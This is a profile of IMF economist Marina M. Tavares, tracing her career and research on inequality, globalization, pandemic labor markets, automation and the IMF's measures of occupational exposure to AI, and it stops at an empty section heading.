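# Marina M. Tavares, IMF economist: career, research background and work on AI and labor

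## Who is Marina M. Tavares, and how did she come to the IMF?

Marina M. Tavares, who also publishes as Marina Mendes Tavares, is a macroeconomist in the Research Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She works on inequality and labor markets, and since 2023 she has also written about artificial intelligence.

Most readers come across Marina M. Tavares's name through the estimate that almost 40 percent of the world's employment is in occupations exposed to AI. She and seven IMF colleagues published it in January 2024 in Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues' *Gen-AI* (2024), which lists her last of the eight authors. "Exposed" means that the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do; the term doesn't indicate whether the worker gains or loses. The head of the IMF still uses the figure. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published on October 15, Georgieva (2026)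 wrote that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI", with about 60 percent in advanced economies, and credited the estimate to IMF research.

### From Rio de Janeiro to Mexico City

The fullest record of her career is an October 2023 CV, the IMF's *Marina Mendes Tavares* (2023). She earned a bachelor's in economics from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 2003. She worked as a research assistant at MCM Consultores Associados, a Brazilian consultancy, from January 2001 to December 2002, and at BNDES, Brazil's national development bank, from April 2002 to November 2003. She co-wrote two articles for the bank's journal, one on payments in Brazilian retailing and one on the spread of resorts.

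She then earned a master's degree in 2006 from the National Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IMPA), in a field that her IMF researcher page, *Marina Mendes Tavares*, lists as math. This was useful preparation for her later research, much of which uses models of a whole economy in which households differ in income, wealth or skill. Economists usually have to solve such models by computer because they have no pencil-and-paper solution. Her CV lists Fortran, Stata and Matlab.

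By the spring of 2007 she was at the University of Minnesota, leading recitation sections in introductory microeconomics. She worked there as a teaching assistant and then as an instructor. From June 2008 to July 2011, while finishing her graduate work, she was a research assistant at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks. She earned a master's degree in economics from Minnesota in 2010 and her doctorate in 2011.

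Her CV and IMF profiles don't give the subject of her doctoral thesis, and no university or library record of the thesis has been found. She later wrote papers on inequality and social mobility, so the thesis may have covered similar topics, but this is a guess.

From July 2011 to December 2013, Tavares was an assistant professor at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City. She taught advanced macroeconomics every semester. She also taught a graduate course and ran a seminar in macroeconomics, jointly with the economist Tim Kehoe in 2013. Her CV lists no other faculty post, and she went directly from ITAM to Washington.

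### Posts at the IMF

According to the IMF's CV for Tavares, she joined the Fund in January 2014 as a contractual economist, on a temporary contract, in the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department (SPR). Her title changed to economist in November 2016, while she was still in SPR. She moved to the Research Department in May 2019.

SPR looks after the IMF's own policies. Its director leads work on institutional strategy, policy design and the review of operations, according to the IMF's *Christian Mumssen, Director of the Strategy, Policy, and Review (SPR) Department* (2025). The Research Department analyzes the world economy, and its director is also the IMF's chief economist, a position Silvana Tenreyro held as of August 2026, according to the IMF's *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026). In *Review of the IMF/FCDO Collaboration on Macroeconomic Research in Low-Income Countries* (2026), outside economists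 Devarajan and O'Connell saw a potential tension between the two functions. Researchers are supposed to produce new ideas based on evidence, while a policy department has to keep the institution's policies and messages consistent. Tavares worked in SPR for a little over five years and has been in the Research Department since 2019.

Tavares also held her first leading role at the Fund in the collaboration they reviewed. In March 2012 Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) began paying the IMF to do more research on the economies of low-income countries. The money went to two units, one in the Research Department and one in SPR. According to the IMF's *Macro Research for Development*, it was used to hire researchers, organize conferences and work with national authorities. In 2020 the British government merged DFID into the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO),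 so some of Tavares's profiles call the same project "IMF-DFID" and others "FCDO-IMF".

Within this project Tavares led the group on inequality, which built models to work out who gains and who loses from an economic policy. The dates of her appointment are approximate. *Mendes Tavares*, a University of Rome Tor Vergata speaker profile for a June 2017 conference, describes her as the group's leader, and the IMF's researcher page places the role before her move to the Research Department. So she held it during her SPR years and had left it by May 2019. Her SPR years cover the end of the project's first phase, all of its second and most of its third, going by the periods in the IMF's *Topic 5*, and inequality was a theme of all three phases.

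The British money may also explain how she came to the IMF, although the evidence is circumstantial. Devarajan and O'Connell found that the project let both units hire economists, mostly from universities, as visiting scholars or on temporary contracts, and roughly estimated that one in five later joined the regular staff. Tavares came from a university to one of the two departments on a temporary contract, worked on the project, and had a post without the "contractual" label less than three years later. That fits the pattern closely, but none of her profiles states who paid for the contract.

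Tavares taught five times between November 2017 and November 2022 in an internal course for IMF economists on using heterogeneous-agent models, in which households differ, for policy analysis. She also taught an external course on gender and macroeconomics in October 2020. She helped organize IMF workshops on macroeconomic policy and income inequality in 2014, 2015 and 2017. After changing departments, she helped organize two conferences on structural reforms that the IMF held with the OECD and the World Bank.

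Tavares was probably promoted from economist to senior economist between late 2023 and spring 2025. Her CV and researcher page both listed her as "Economist" in October 2023. A profile on the development research site VoxDev, *Marina M. Tavares*, lists her as "Senior Economist" in the Research Department's Climate Change Structural Reforms Division. The profile is undated but appears beside an article of hers from March 20, 2025. She also describes herself as a senior economist on the social network Bluesky, where her posts date from January and April 2025 (Tavares, 2025, *Marina M. Tavares*). Her author profile on the IMF blog still lists her as "economist", but the newest post there is from March 2022, so it doesn't count against the later title.

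Tavares was still publishing from the IMF in January 2026, when she and seven co-authors released *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills in job advertisements. The paper does not give their job titles, and the last one that can be confirmed for her is "senior economist."

### Whose views the papers give

The studies on AI exposure and on new skills are both IMF Staff Discussion Notes. The Fund describes the series as policy-related work by individual staff members, generally brief and in nontechnical language, published to invite comment and debate. Each note opens with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board. A footnote in the note by Cazzaniga and colleagues adds that readers should not attribute the views to the institution and that any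 remaining errors are the authors' responsibility.

The notes do not come out without approval, though. Each names the official who authorized it for distribution, and for both of these it was Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist until July 1, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *IMF Top Economist Gourinchas to Step Down to Return to Academia* (2026) reported. The authors of the 2024 note also thank him for "feedback and guidance". In other words, the chief economist commented on the work and cleared it for release, and the text still does not commit the IMF to anything in it. When Georgieva cites the 40 percent as IMF research, she lends the number an authority that the note itself disclaims. (Her description is fair in the ordinary sense, since IMF staff did the research.)

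IMF working papers, the other series in which Tavares often publishes, carry a similar disclaimer and line naming the official who authorized them. They are more technical and far more numerous than Staff Discussion Notes. Devarajan and O’Connell counted 3,640 working papers from 2012 to 2024, or 280 a year, and found that a single paper rarely turns into a policy recommendation. One official told them, "Nobody in the area departments reads working papers." (The area departments handle the IMF's relations with particular countries.) Staff Discussion Notes are one way research does reach the heads of country teams and senior management. This helps explain why the public knows the 2024 note but hardly knows the 2023 working paper in which Tavares and four of the same colleagues set out its method.

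The disclaimers establish who is formally responsible for a text, but not how free the authors felt to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The IMF has faced criticism on that point before. *Research at the IMF* (2013), by the Fund's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examined research produced between 1999 and 2008 and recommended more openness to alternative perspectives. The IMF's follow-up, *Implementation Plan in Response to Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2016), addressed, among other things, "perceptions of message-driven work", meaning the suspicion that some papers set out to support a position the Fund already held. All of the research examined predates Tavares's arrival by at least five years, and the criticism is not evidence that anyone steered the AI studies. It is a reason to read "the views of the authors" as a statement about responsibility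 and to judge each paper's independence by its methods and results.

It is also hard to know how much of a joint paper to credit to any one author. Tavares's record in the economics database RePEc, under the name *Marina Mendes Tavares*, covers more than a decade of papers, and every one has at least one co-author. The order of names doesn't help much. Both Staff Discussion Notes list their authors alphabetically, so Tavares's position at the end doesn't mark her as the senior researcher, as it often would in laboratory science. Some of her working papers don't use alphabetical order. The 2023 paper on AI exposure lists Pizzinelli, Panton, Tavares, Cazzaniga and Li, and a 2025 paper on AI and inequality lists Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli. The order in these papers may reflect who did more of the work, but it is weak evidence of what any of them believed.

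The 2024 note is good evidence of what the team found but weak evidence of what Tavares herself thinks. Its eight co-authors agreed to publish it, and probably to little more than that. One may have doubted an assumption in the model, and another may have wanted stronger policy advice, but the final wording would not show either disagreement. The wording also reflects comments from colleagues and the chief economist.

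Public appearances make this even less clear. In November 2024 Tavares gave a talk on the note, but its contents are not necessarily her own position. The first page of the slides, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues' *Gen-AI*, lists all eight names above the usual disclaimer.

Tavares writes more personally on Bluesky, where her account includes the line "My opinions are my own." On April 22, 2025, she posted there about "my new research" on older workers and AI in the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly report on the global economy. Her wording credits the research to her, but the three earlier chapters of that report listed on her CV had between five and nine authors each.

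## What did she study before artificial intelligence?

Before 2023, Tavares wrote about taxes, trade, the pandemic, employment law and climate policy, mostly studying who gains and who loses when an economy changes. The earliest paper in her RePEc record, written with Carlos Urrutia in 2013, is about inequality and social mobility in the United States. At the IMF, she and her colleagues studied who gains and loses across whole countries, many of them poor, and sometimes from reforms that the IMF itself was recommending.

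### The inequality toolkit

In 2015 the IMF began a pilot program to analyze inequality as part of its regular work on individual countries. One reason, according to an IMF guidance note, is that some reforms hurt particular groups, which can turn the public against reform altogether. Economists advising a government therefore needed a way to estimate those effects in advance.

Tavares led the group that built the "Macroeconomic and Distributional Analysis Toolkit". The toolkit centers on a heterogeneous-agent model, which the IMF dates to the two years from April 2015. *The Welfare Implications of Fiscal Consolidations in Low-income Countries* (Peralta-Alva, Tam and colleagues, 2019) describes the accompanying software. A user who knows little programming can fit the model to a new country through a graphical interface, simulate a reform and export the results to Excel.

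Ethiopia was the first pilot. In *Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, a November 2015 report, IMF staff put the country's Gini coefficient at 30, among the lowest in the world. (The Gini measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same, to 100 if one person has everything.) They used a model based on Ethiopian household data to examine two reforms the Fund wanted. One would cut back tax incentives, and the other would end a rule that made commercial banks buy bonds worth 27 percent of their new loans to finance the state development bank.

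*The IMF & Inequality* (De Oliveira, 2015), a summary for the New Rules for Global Finance Coalition, links ending the bond rule to a 3 percent rise in private investment. The two reforms together helped manufacturing more than farming, and food became cheaper, so city households gained more than rural ones. Cash transfers to the rural poor offset the rise in inequality. Tavares's CV lists the report, and she also gave a talk at the National Bank of Ethiopia in 2015.

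Her work on Brazil is harder to connect to the toolkit. She was one of ten economists who prepared Barbosa, Góes and colleagues' *Brazil Selected Issues* (2017), which has a chapter on how a pension reform would affect different groups. In 2019, the toolkit team listed seven countries where IMF staff had applied the model (Benin, Cambodia, the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, the Philippines, Senegal and Serbia), and Brazil was not among them. The pension chapter may have used other methods. The list may also be incomplete, since Stefania Fabrizio, a frequent co-author of Tavares, counts 19 country studies in her slides on an IMF tool of the same general design.

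*Macro-Structural Policies and Income Inequality in Low-Income Developing Countries* (2017), which Tavares wrote with Fabrizio, Furceri and five others, draws broader lessons. Poor people in these countries tend to work in unproductive sectors and cannot easily leave them, so a reform that raises productivity elsewhere leaves them further behind. Banking reforms can widen inequality if few people have access to a bank. Even a reform that increases farm output can widen it if better-off farmers get most of the gain. The team drew on statistics covering three decades of reforms and on simulations of individual countries. They cautioned that the statistical associations don't establish causes and that the simulation results depend on the model and the values chosen for it.

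### How a tax rise reaches a household

The toolkit's method is easiest to follow in a study of Ethiopian taxes, *Tax Revenues in Low-Income Countries* (Peralta-Alva, Tam and colleagues, 2023). The study examines what it costs a poor country to raise more revenue and who bears that cost. Low-income countries collect about 15 percent of GDP in tax, half the share in advanced economies, so many want to collect more. An earlier version, the 2019 working paper, sets out the steps in detail.

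The team first described the model's households. In the 2019 version, 69 percent of people live in the countryside, 28 percent in cities, and 3 percent are large farmers. Nobody can move between regions. Rural households divide their time between growing food on their own land and working for wages on large farms, which also grow crops for export. City households divide theirs between informal services and formal jobs in manufacturing, which here includes modern businesses such as banks and telecom companies.

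Luck then makes the households different. A rural household may have a bad harvest, and a city worker may lose a job. Neither can insure against this, so they have to rely on savings. Households that start out identical can end up with very different incomes and wealth, and the model counts how many are in each position.

Each year a city household decides how much to work in each sector and how much to save, within this budget:

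C + b′ = (1 − τ)wεh + S(1 − h) + (1 + r)b

C is spending and b′ is the savings carried into next year. On the right, w is the formal wage, ε is the household's luck, h is the share of its time in formal work and τ is the income tax rate. S(1 − h) is what the household earns from informal services in the rest of its time, and the last term is its existing savings b plus interest at rate r.

Personal income tax enters through τ, so it affects only formal wages. Value added tax (VAT) is part of C because it raises the prices of food and manufactured goods, but not of informal services. Manufacturing firms and large farmers pay corporate tax, which affects most households through wages, prices and the return on savings.

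A computer solves this problem for every kind of household and adds up the answers. It adjusts five prices (food, services, the two regions' wages and the interest rate) until supply equals demand in every market. The team chose the model's remaining values to make the result resemble Ethiopia in 2011. The model matches consumption inequality well, with a Gini of 26 in the countryside and 40 in the cities, but food makes up only 34 percent of its output, against 42 percent in the data.

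Then the team raised one tax at a time, by enough to bring in another 2 percent of GDP, and solved the model again. The effective VAT rate had to rise from 6.45 to 10.5 percent. Personal income tax had to rise from 5.55 to 15.2 percent because its base is much smaller.

The last step is to express the damage as a single number, λ, the permanent percentage change in consumption that would affect people as much as the reform does:

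1 + λ = exp[(W₁ − W₀)(1 − β)/(1 + γ + ψ)]

W₀ and W₁ are average lifetime well-being without and with the tax rise. β is the weight people put on next year relative to this year (0.96), and γ and ψ are how much they value manufactured goods and services relative to food. The table gives the results as losses, and for the 2019 version it compares the long-run situation before and after the tax rise. The 2023 figures come from the team's undated summary of the published article, *Tax revenues in low-income countries*.

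| Tax raised | City households, 2019 version | Rural households, 2019 version | Whole country, 2019 version | Whole country, 2023 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 0.68% | 5.17% | 3.89% | 4.37% |
| Personal income tax | 3.77% | 3.13% | 3.31% | 1.7% |
| Corporate tax | 2.80% | 2.02% | 2.24% | 1.25% |

In the 2019 version, VAT reduces output by 1.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for corporate tax and 6.2 percent for personal income tax. However, it causes the largest loss of well-being, and rural households lose over seven times as much as city households. Everyone pays the tax, but the government in the model spends the revenue on manufactured goods, which are made in cities, so part of the money returns to city households. Critics of VAT usually object that poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. The team found a second problem, a transfer from rural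 to city households, which a model with a single region could not have shown.

That ranking stayed the same after peer review, but the conclusion about urban and rural households changed. In 2019 the team reported that the burden of the two income taxes falls fairly evenly on city and countryside. In the published article, the rural population bears a disproportionate share whichever tax goes up. The estimated losses from the income taxes also fell by almost half between versions. The finding that VAT hurts most is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

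The team also studied how a government could compensate people. In the 2019 version, giving rural households half of the new VAT revenue in cash removes about two-thirds of the total loss. In the published article, transfers worth three-quarters of the revenue eliminate it.

A large limitation of these numbers is that households in the main experiments get nothing from what the government buys. A real government might spend the money on clinics or roads, so the table shows the cost of taxation without its benefits. This assumption also makes cash transfers look better, as Peralta-Alva and colleagues acknowledged. Ethiopia lacked the long-running household surveys needed to measure how incomes vary from year to year, so the team borrowed one key value from other research and found that changing it made little difference. The ban on migration is less of a problem than it looks because, the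 team argued, people in developing countries rarely move in response to a modest tax change.

### Globalization and the pandemic

Some of Tavares's work on winners and losers uses historical data instead of simulated households. She and the economist Valentin Lang used data on 147 countries from 1970 to 2014 to study who had gained from globalization. They published *The Distribution of Gains from Globalization* as an IMF working paper in 2018, and a journal version followed in 2024.

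Richer countries may open up because they are rich, so a simple comparison could mistake a result of growth for its cause. To address this, Lang and Tavares used the fact that a country is likely to open up when its neighbors do, for reasons that have little to do with its own income. They found large income gains for countries in the early and middle stages of globalization, but the gains shrank as countries became more open, until they were no longer statistically detectable. Within countries, the gains went mostly to people with the highest incomes, so inequality rose, although domestic policies could soften the effect.

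The method assumes that neighbors' openness affects a country's income only through that country's own openness. This is hard to guarantee, since neighbors share wars, booms and commodity prices. The study also measures globalization as a whole, so its results are of little use for predicting the effect of a single trade agreement.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reports, many from the United States, suggested that women were losing more work than men, and commentators began to speak of a "she-cession". Bluedorn, Caselli, Hansen, Shibata and Tavares checked this in 38 advanced and emerging economies, using quarterly employment rates. Their study, *Gender and Employment in the COVID-19 Recession*, came out as an IMF working paper in 2021 and in the journal *Labour Economics* in 2023.

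They found the pattern in over half to two-thirds of the countries, and it typically lasted only a quarter or two. The she-cessions were closely tied to falls in women's share of jobs within industries, not only to women working more often in businesses that closed, such as restaurants and shops. The sample did not include the poorest countries, so the findings may not apply to them. Employment rates also miss some of the damage, because a mother who kept her job but cut her hours to look after children still counts as employed.

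### Firms and green jobs

Tavares has also worked for years with José-María Da-Rocha and Diego Restuccia on why some economies are less productive than others. In *Firing Costs, Misallocation, and Aggregate Productivity* (2019), they studied laws that make it expensive to dismiss workers. The usual objection to such laws is that they keep people in jobs where they produce less than they could elsewhere. The three economists found that the laws also affect how productive firms become over time. In their model, firing costs equal to five years' wages reduce productivity by more than 20 percent, and about four-fifths of that loss comes from the effect on firms' own productivity. Five years' wages is a very high cost, so this estimate applies to an extreme policy. This research is mostly about the size of the economy and less about how its output is shared.

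Her work on green jobs, which again focused on individual workers, continued alongside her AI research from 2022 to 2024. She and her co-authors rated occupations by how much they involve protecting the environment and how closely they are tied to polluting industries, then used surveys to see who held them. In *Transitioning to a Greener Labor Market* (2022), she and colleagues including Bluedorn and Hansen found that green jobs tended to pay better and go to more skilled, urban workers. Workers rarely moved into them from polluting jobs, so the people most likely to lose from climate policy were not well placed to benefit from it. In 2024 Tavares and other colleagues extended the work to gender and found that men held most green jobs.

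Tavares also co-wrote papers on market power and monetary policy, which found that firms with more power over their prices respond less when a central bank changes interest rates.

By 2022 she and her colleagues were using data on individual workers in many countries, including in a study of how Europeans moved between jobs. She also had years of experience with models of how a change in the economy affects different households.

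## How did her work turn to artificial intelligence?

Tavares published her first paper on AI in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Two earlier lines of research led toward it: a theory of automation, developed with Lukasz Drozd of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and two IMF studies of digital work during the pandemic. She doesn't appear to have explained publicly why she took up AI, so the connection between these projects is inferred from what she published, when, and with whom.

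### Automation and the labor share

Drozd and Tavares first wrote together in April 2020, when they published a note on responding to COVID-19. Two years later, Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) examined an old puzzle in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*. Machines have been replacing human work for generations, yet the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, stayed roughly constant for much of that time. It has declined in recent decades, although economists disagree about how to measure the fall.

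In their model, making a product takes a fixed set of tasks. A worker can do any task with one unit of labor. A machine needs k(q) units of capital to do task q, and the tasks are ranked so that k(q) rises with q. If w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital, a firm automates every task for which

r · k(q) < w

and leaves the rest to people. With L units of labor and K units of capital in use, the labor share is wL/(wL + rK). Only machines that complete a step by themselves count as automation. A pneumatic hammer does, but an ordinary hammer only helps the person holding it.

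How the labor share changes depends on which machines improve. In an invented example, a product takes 100 tasks. Workers do 60 of them for $1 each and machines do the other 40 for $20 in total, so labor gets 75 percent of the $80 cost. Then machines improve at only ten of the workers' tasks, where they become slightly cheaper than a worker. Labor now gets $50 out of almost $80, or about 63 percent, and the product is hardly any cheaper.

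Now suppose instead that every machine becomes twice as productive. The same ten tasks go to machines, at an average of 75 cents each, but the 40 tasks machines already did now cost $10 instead of $20. The product costs $67.50, and labor gets 74 percent of that, almost the same share as before. The product is also 16 percent cheaper, so wages buy more.

Drozd and colleagues showed that broad progress of the second kind can go on indefinitely with a constant labor share. This requires one particular distribution of tasks, which produces the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard equation in economics in which workers and owners of capital receive fixed shares of income. An influential earlier theory, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, relied on people inventing new tasks to replace the ones they lost. Drozd and colleagues needed less, because people can do many different tasks and the economy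 keeps changing which ones it uses, so improvements in machines spread widely. This can be enough to protect labor's share, provided that people would not be too unproductive at the tasks already automated.

Information technology may break the pattern. A company can save much of the work of building a machine by adding a chip and some code. Adding them takes a fixed amount of work, so the net saving is greatest for the machines that are hardest to build, which are the ones for complex tasks that people still do. Progress then resembles the first example more than the second.

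In *Generative AI* (2024), an article for the Philadelphia Fed, Drozd and Tavares made a similar argument about AI. They expected generative AI mostly to automate tasks that people do now, rather than improve tasks that machines already do. If it's much more productive than the people it replaces, workers could still be better off because their pay would buy more. But they warned that workers' share of national income could fall permanently, even if everyone still had a job. According to Central Banking's *AI threatens labour’s share of income, research finds*, they thought the reassurance that AI won't completely displace human labor "misses the point".

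The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, considers a dramatic and lasting fall in the labor share highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. This is a good answer to fears of permanent mass unemployment but a weaker one to Drozd and Tavares, whose argument already allows for full employment.

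Recent data do not settle the question. Richard Audoly, an economist at the New York Fed, told S&P Global (2026) that the US labor share appeared to be falling across all industries. But Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, said in the same article that the years since the pandemic have so far looked similar to earlier ones. The fall is consistent with the theory, but it isn't evidence that AI is responsible.

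### Digital jobs in the pandemic

When COVID-19 moved meetings, shopping and restaurant orders online, many economists expected a lasting rise in demand for workers with computer skills. At the IMF, Tavares helped test this for the United States in *Did the COVID-19 Recession Increase the Demand for Digital Occupations* (Soh, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2022).

They used O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations, to score each occupation from 0 to 100 on how much computer knowledge it requires and how central computers are to the work. They called the top half "digital". Then they used a household survey and job advertisements from the website Indeed to compare regions the recession hit hard with regions it hit less.

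The digital share of jobs rose more in the hard-hit regions because digital jobs shrank less than others, not because employers wanted more digital workers. By mid-2022, the difference between regions had returned to its pre-pandemic level.

*Digitalization during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a Staff Discussion Note that Tavares wrote with Jaumotte, Li and five other colleagues, extended the question to other advanced economies. The share of workers using a computer with internet access rose from 56 to 61 percent in two years, and countries that started behind tended to catch up. The team estimated that employment losses in less digitalized countries would have been a third smaller in 2020 if their industries had been as digitalized as those near the top of the sample.

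Again they found little sign of a permanent shift toward digital occupations. They wrote that this was probably because most businesses had bought technology to operate without personal contact and had not fundamentally changed how they produced things. Working from home looked more durable. In Europe, the share of workers who usually did so rose from 5 percent before the crisis to more than 16 percent in 2021. The team had only two full years of data and called its results preliminary.

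### Measuring exposure and complementarity

Seven months later Tavares and four colleagues applied a similar method to AI in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). They also scored occupations with O*NET, divided them at the median and matched the scores to surveys of workers. They cited the digital jobs paper and Tavares's study of green jobs as earlier uses of O*NET.

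They started from an existing index, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, Aⱼ, and the exposure of occupation i is a weighted average:

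AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ(Aⱼ × Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ) / Σⱼ(Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ)

Lⱼᵢ is how common ability j is in the occupation, and Iⱼᵢ is how important it is. The index covers software that finds patterns and makes predictions, including language models, but not AI that thinks and acts autonomously.

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar scores on this index, although AI may affect them very differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a second measure, complementarity, of how likely AI is to assist people in an occupation rather than replace them. They chose 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, added the level of training a job requires, and grouped these features into six components.

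| Component | Job features | Why AI might assist rather than replace |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | People may prefer a human, such as a lawyer addressing a jury |
| Responsibility | For results, for others' health and safety | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | Replacing the worker would also take expensive machinery |
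| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | Society may insist on human oversight |
| Routine | Low automation, unstructured work | The work is hard to reduce to rules |
| Skills | Education, training and experience | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Each feature has a score of up to 100. The team averaged the features within each component, averaged the six components, and divided by 100 to get complementarity, θ. The lowest value is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58. Complementarity then reduces the exposure score:

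C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × [1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ)]

θₘᵢₙ is the lowest value, 0.31, so hand cutters keep their whole exposure score. An occupation with median complementarity keeps 73 percent of its score (1 − 0.27), and the surgeons keep 53 percent (1 − 0.47).

Judges and telemarketers illustrate the adjustment. Both are highly exposed, but judges have high complementarity and telemarketers have very little. The paper gives no exact θ for either, but an occupation above the median keeps between 53 and 73 percent of its exposure, and one below it keeps between 73 and 100 percent. From the same initial exposure, telemarketers therefore end up with a higher adjusted score than judges, which represents a greater risk of replacement. Among broad groups of occupations, clerical workers have the highest adjusted exposure, while managers and professionals rank lower than they did before the adjustment.

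### Results from six countries

The team applied both measures to surveys of workers aged 16 to 64 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, from various years between 2018 and 2022. They rated an occupation "high" in exposure or complementarity if it scored above the median occupation on that measure.

The UK and the US were the most exposed because they have more professionals and managers. They also had the largest shares of workers in the riskiest group, with high exposure and low complementarity (32 percent in the UK and 29.7 percent in the US). In Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, nearly 40 percent of workers were in highly exposed jobs, about half of them with low complementarity. India had only 26 percent in highly exposed jobs, 12 percent with low complementarity, because so many Indians work in agriculture.

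The paper puts 51.9 percent of British workers and 49.8 percent of American workers in "highly complementary occupations", in a passage about jobs that are also highly exposed. But the US figure can't be the share of workers in jobs with both features. The paper reports that 68 percent of American women and 51 percent of American men are in exposed jobs, or about 60 percent of all workers. Subtracting the 29.7 percent in exposed jobs with low complementarity leaves about 30 percent in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity.

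The results within countries bear on Tavares's older question of who gains and who loses. Women were more exposed to AI than men in every country studied except India. They held more of the professional jobs that AI may assist and, in most of the countries, more of the clerical jobs that it may replace. Exposed jobs with low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, while those with high complementarity were concentrated at the top. If the measure is right, the risks of AI are widely shared and the benefits go mainly to people who already earn the most.

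### Problems with the measure

The complementarity measure depends on the authors' judgment, as they acknowledged. They chose the job features and gave all six components the same weight, so training alone counts as much as the three features of criticality together. To test these choices, they left out one component at a time. With all six, more exposed occupations tend to have slightly higher complementarity (a correlation of 0.17). Without the skills component, the relationship reverses (a correlation of −0.21).

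Pizzinelli and colleagues concluded that no single component drives the results, and most broad occupation groups keep roughly the same rank when the skills component is removed. Professionals are the exception, and because they are central to the paper's account of who benefits, that account depends heavily on treating long training as an advantage. Long training could also plausibly be a disadvantage, since AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that takes people years to learn.

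The authors also chose how much weight to give complementarity in the adjustment. They wrote that society may become more willing to leave decisions to AI as the technology improves, which would make complementarity less important, or less willing if AI proves unreliable. When they halved the weight, substantial gaps in exposure remained between the rich countries and most of the emerging economies. With full weight, those gaps almost closed, except for India. The finding that countries face similar risks after the adjustment is therefore much less secure than the finding that rich countries are more exposed before it.

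A high exposure score means that AI could be relevant to a job, not that any employer has started using it. The authors noted that adoption also depends on computer infrastructure and on what labor costs relative to capital. Tavares's work with Drozd shows why relative costs matter, because a firm automates a task only when the machine is cheaper than the worker, and in a country with low wages it may not be. Even where adoption is low, workers could lose their jobs if a company moved the work abroad and had AI do it there.

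It's also uncertain how well American job descriptions fit other countries. O*NET describes work in the US, and the team applied its scores unchanged to India and Brazil. In a footnote, they argued that differences in equipment are unlikely to alter an occupation's essential activities, and that job classifications already capture some of these differences. For instance, someone in a factory with very little machinery counts as a laborer, not a machine operator. This argument works less well for office jobs. A clerk who works mainly on paper has the same job title as one who works at a computer all day, but AI can take over much less of the paper-based clerk's work. If paper-based clerks are more common in poorer countries, the index overstates exposure there. The team did acknowledge that their approach leaves out differences in tasks between countries.

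They gave several other caveats:

- The measure is a snapshot and leaves out new tasks and jobs that AI may create.
- It ignores links between occupations. If AI lets a manager supervise more people, demand for those workers may rise even though AI can't do their jobs.
- High complementarity doesn't protect an individual who lacks the skills to use AI.

Both measures rank occupations against each other. Tavares and her four co-authors wrote that the exposure index is not suited to estimating how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, and that trying to do so "would not be prudent at this stage". A little over three months later, all five had helped write the note that the 40 percent estimate comes from.

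### The team behind the AI papers

The pandemic research seems to have led to the AI work more directly than the automation theory did, judging by Tavares's co-authors. Carlo Pizzinelli and Longji Li worked on both the digitalization note and the October 2023 paper. Drozd wrote none of the IMF papers on AI, and his article with Tavares on generative AI came out in March 2024, after the first two IMF papers. Tavares's RePEc record lists six AI papers with IMF colleagues between 2023 and May 2025.

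| Co-author | Earlier topics with Tavares | Of the six AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlo Pizzinelli | Labor shortages, digital jobs, digitalization | 5 |
| Longji Li | Labor shortages, digitalization | 4 |
| Mauro Cazzaniga | None listed | 4 |
| Augustus Panton | Structural reforms | 3 |
| Emma Rockall | None listed | 3 |
| Giovanni Melina | None listed | 2 |
| Florence Jaumotte | Climate policy, digitalization, structural reforms | 1 |

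Pizzinelli, her most frequent collaborator on AI, is a labor economist with a 2018 doctorate from Oxford. He has since moved from the Research Department to the European Department, according to VoxDev's *Carlo Pizzinelli*. He and Tavares were the corresponding authors on the October 2023 paper. Cazzaniga was a research assistant at the IMF and later began a doctorate in finance at MIT, according to VoxDev's *Mauro Cazzaniga*. Li had co-written the March 2022 note on labor shortages, and Soh and colleagues thanked him for research assistance later that year. Panton, an IMF colleague, had just finished a note with Tavares on structural reforms in emerging economies.

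Jaumotte and Melina of the IMF and Rockall, then at Stanford University, commented on the October 2023 paper and then joined its five authors to write the January 2024 note. Jaumotte had a larger part than her single AI paper in the table suggests. She authorized the release of both the digital jobs paper and the October 2023 paper, and she presented the digitalization research at a joint seminar of the Korea Development Institute and the Brookings Institution (Jaumotte 2023). Melina later presented the January 2024 note in a webinar for the Joint Vienna Institute, a training center for officials.

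## What has her work on AI and jobs found?

### The 40 percent estimate

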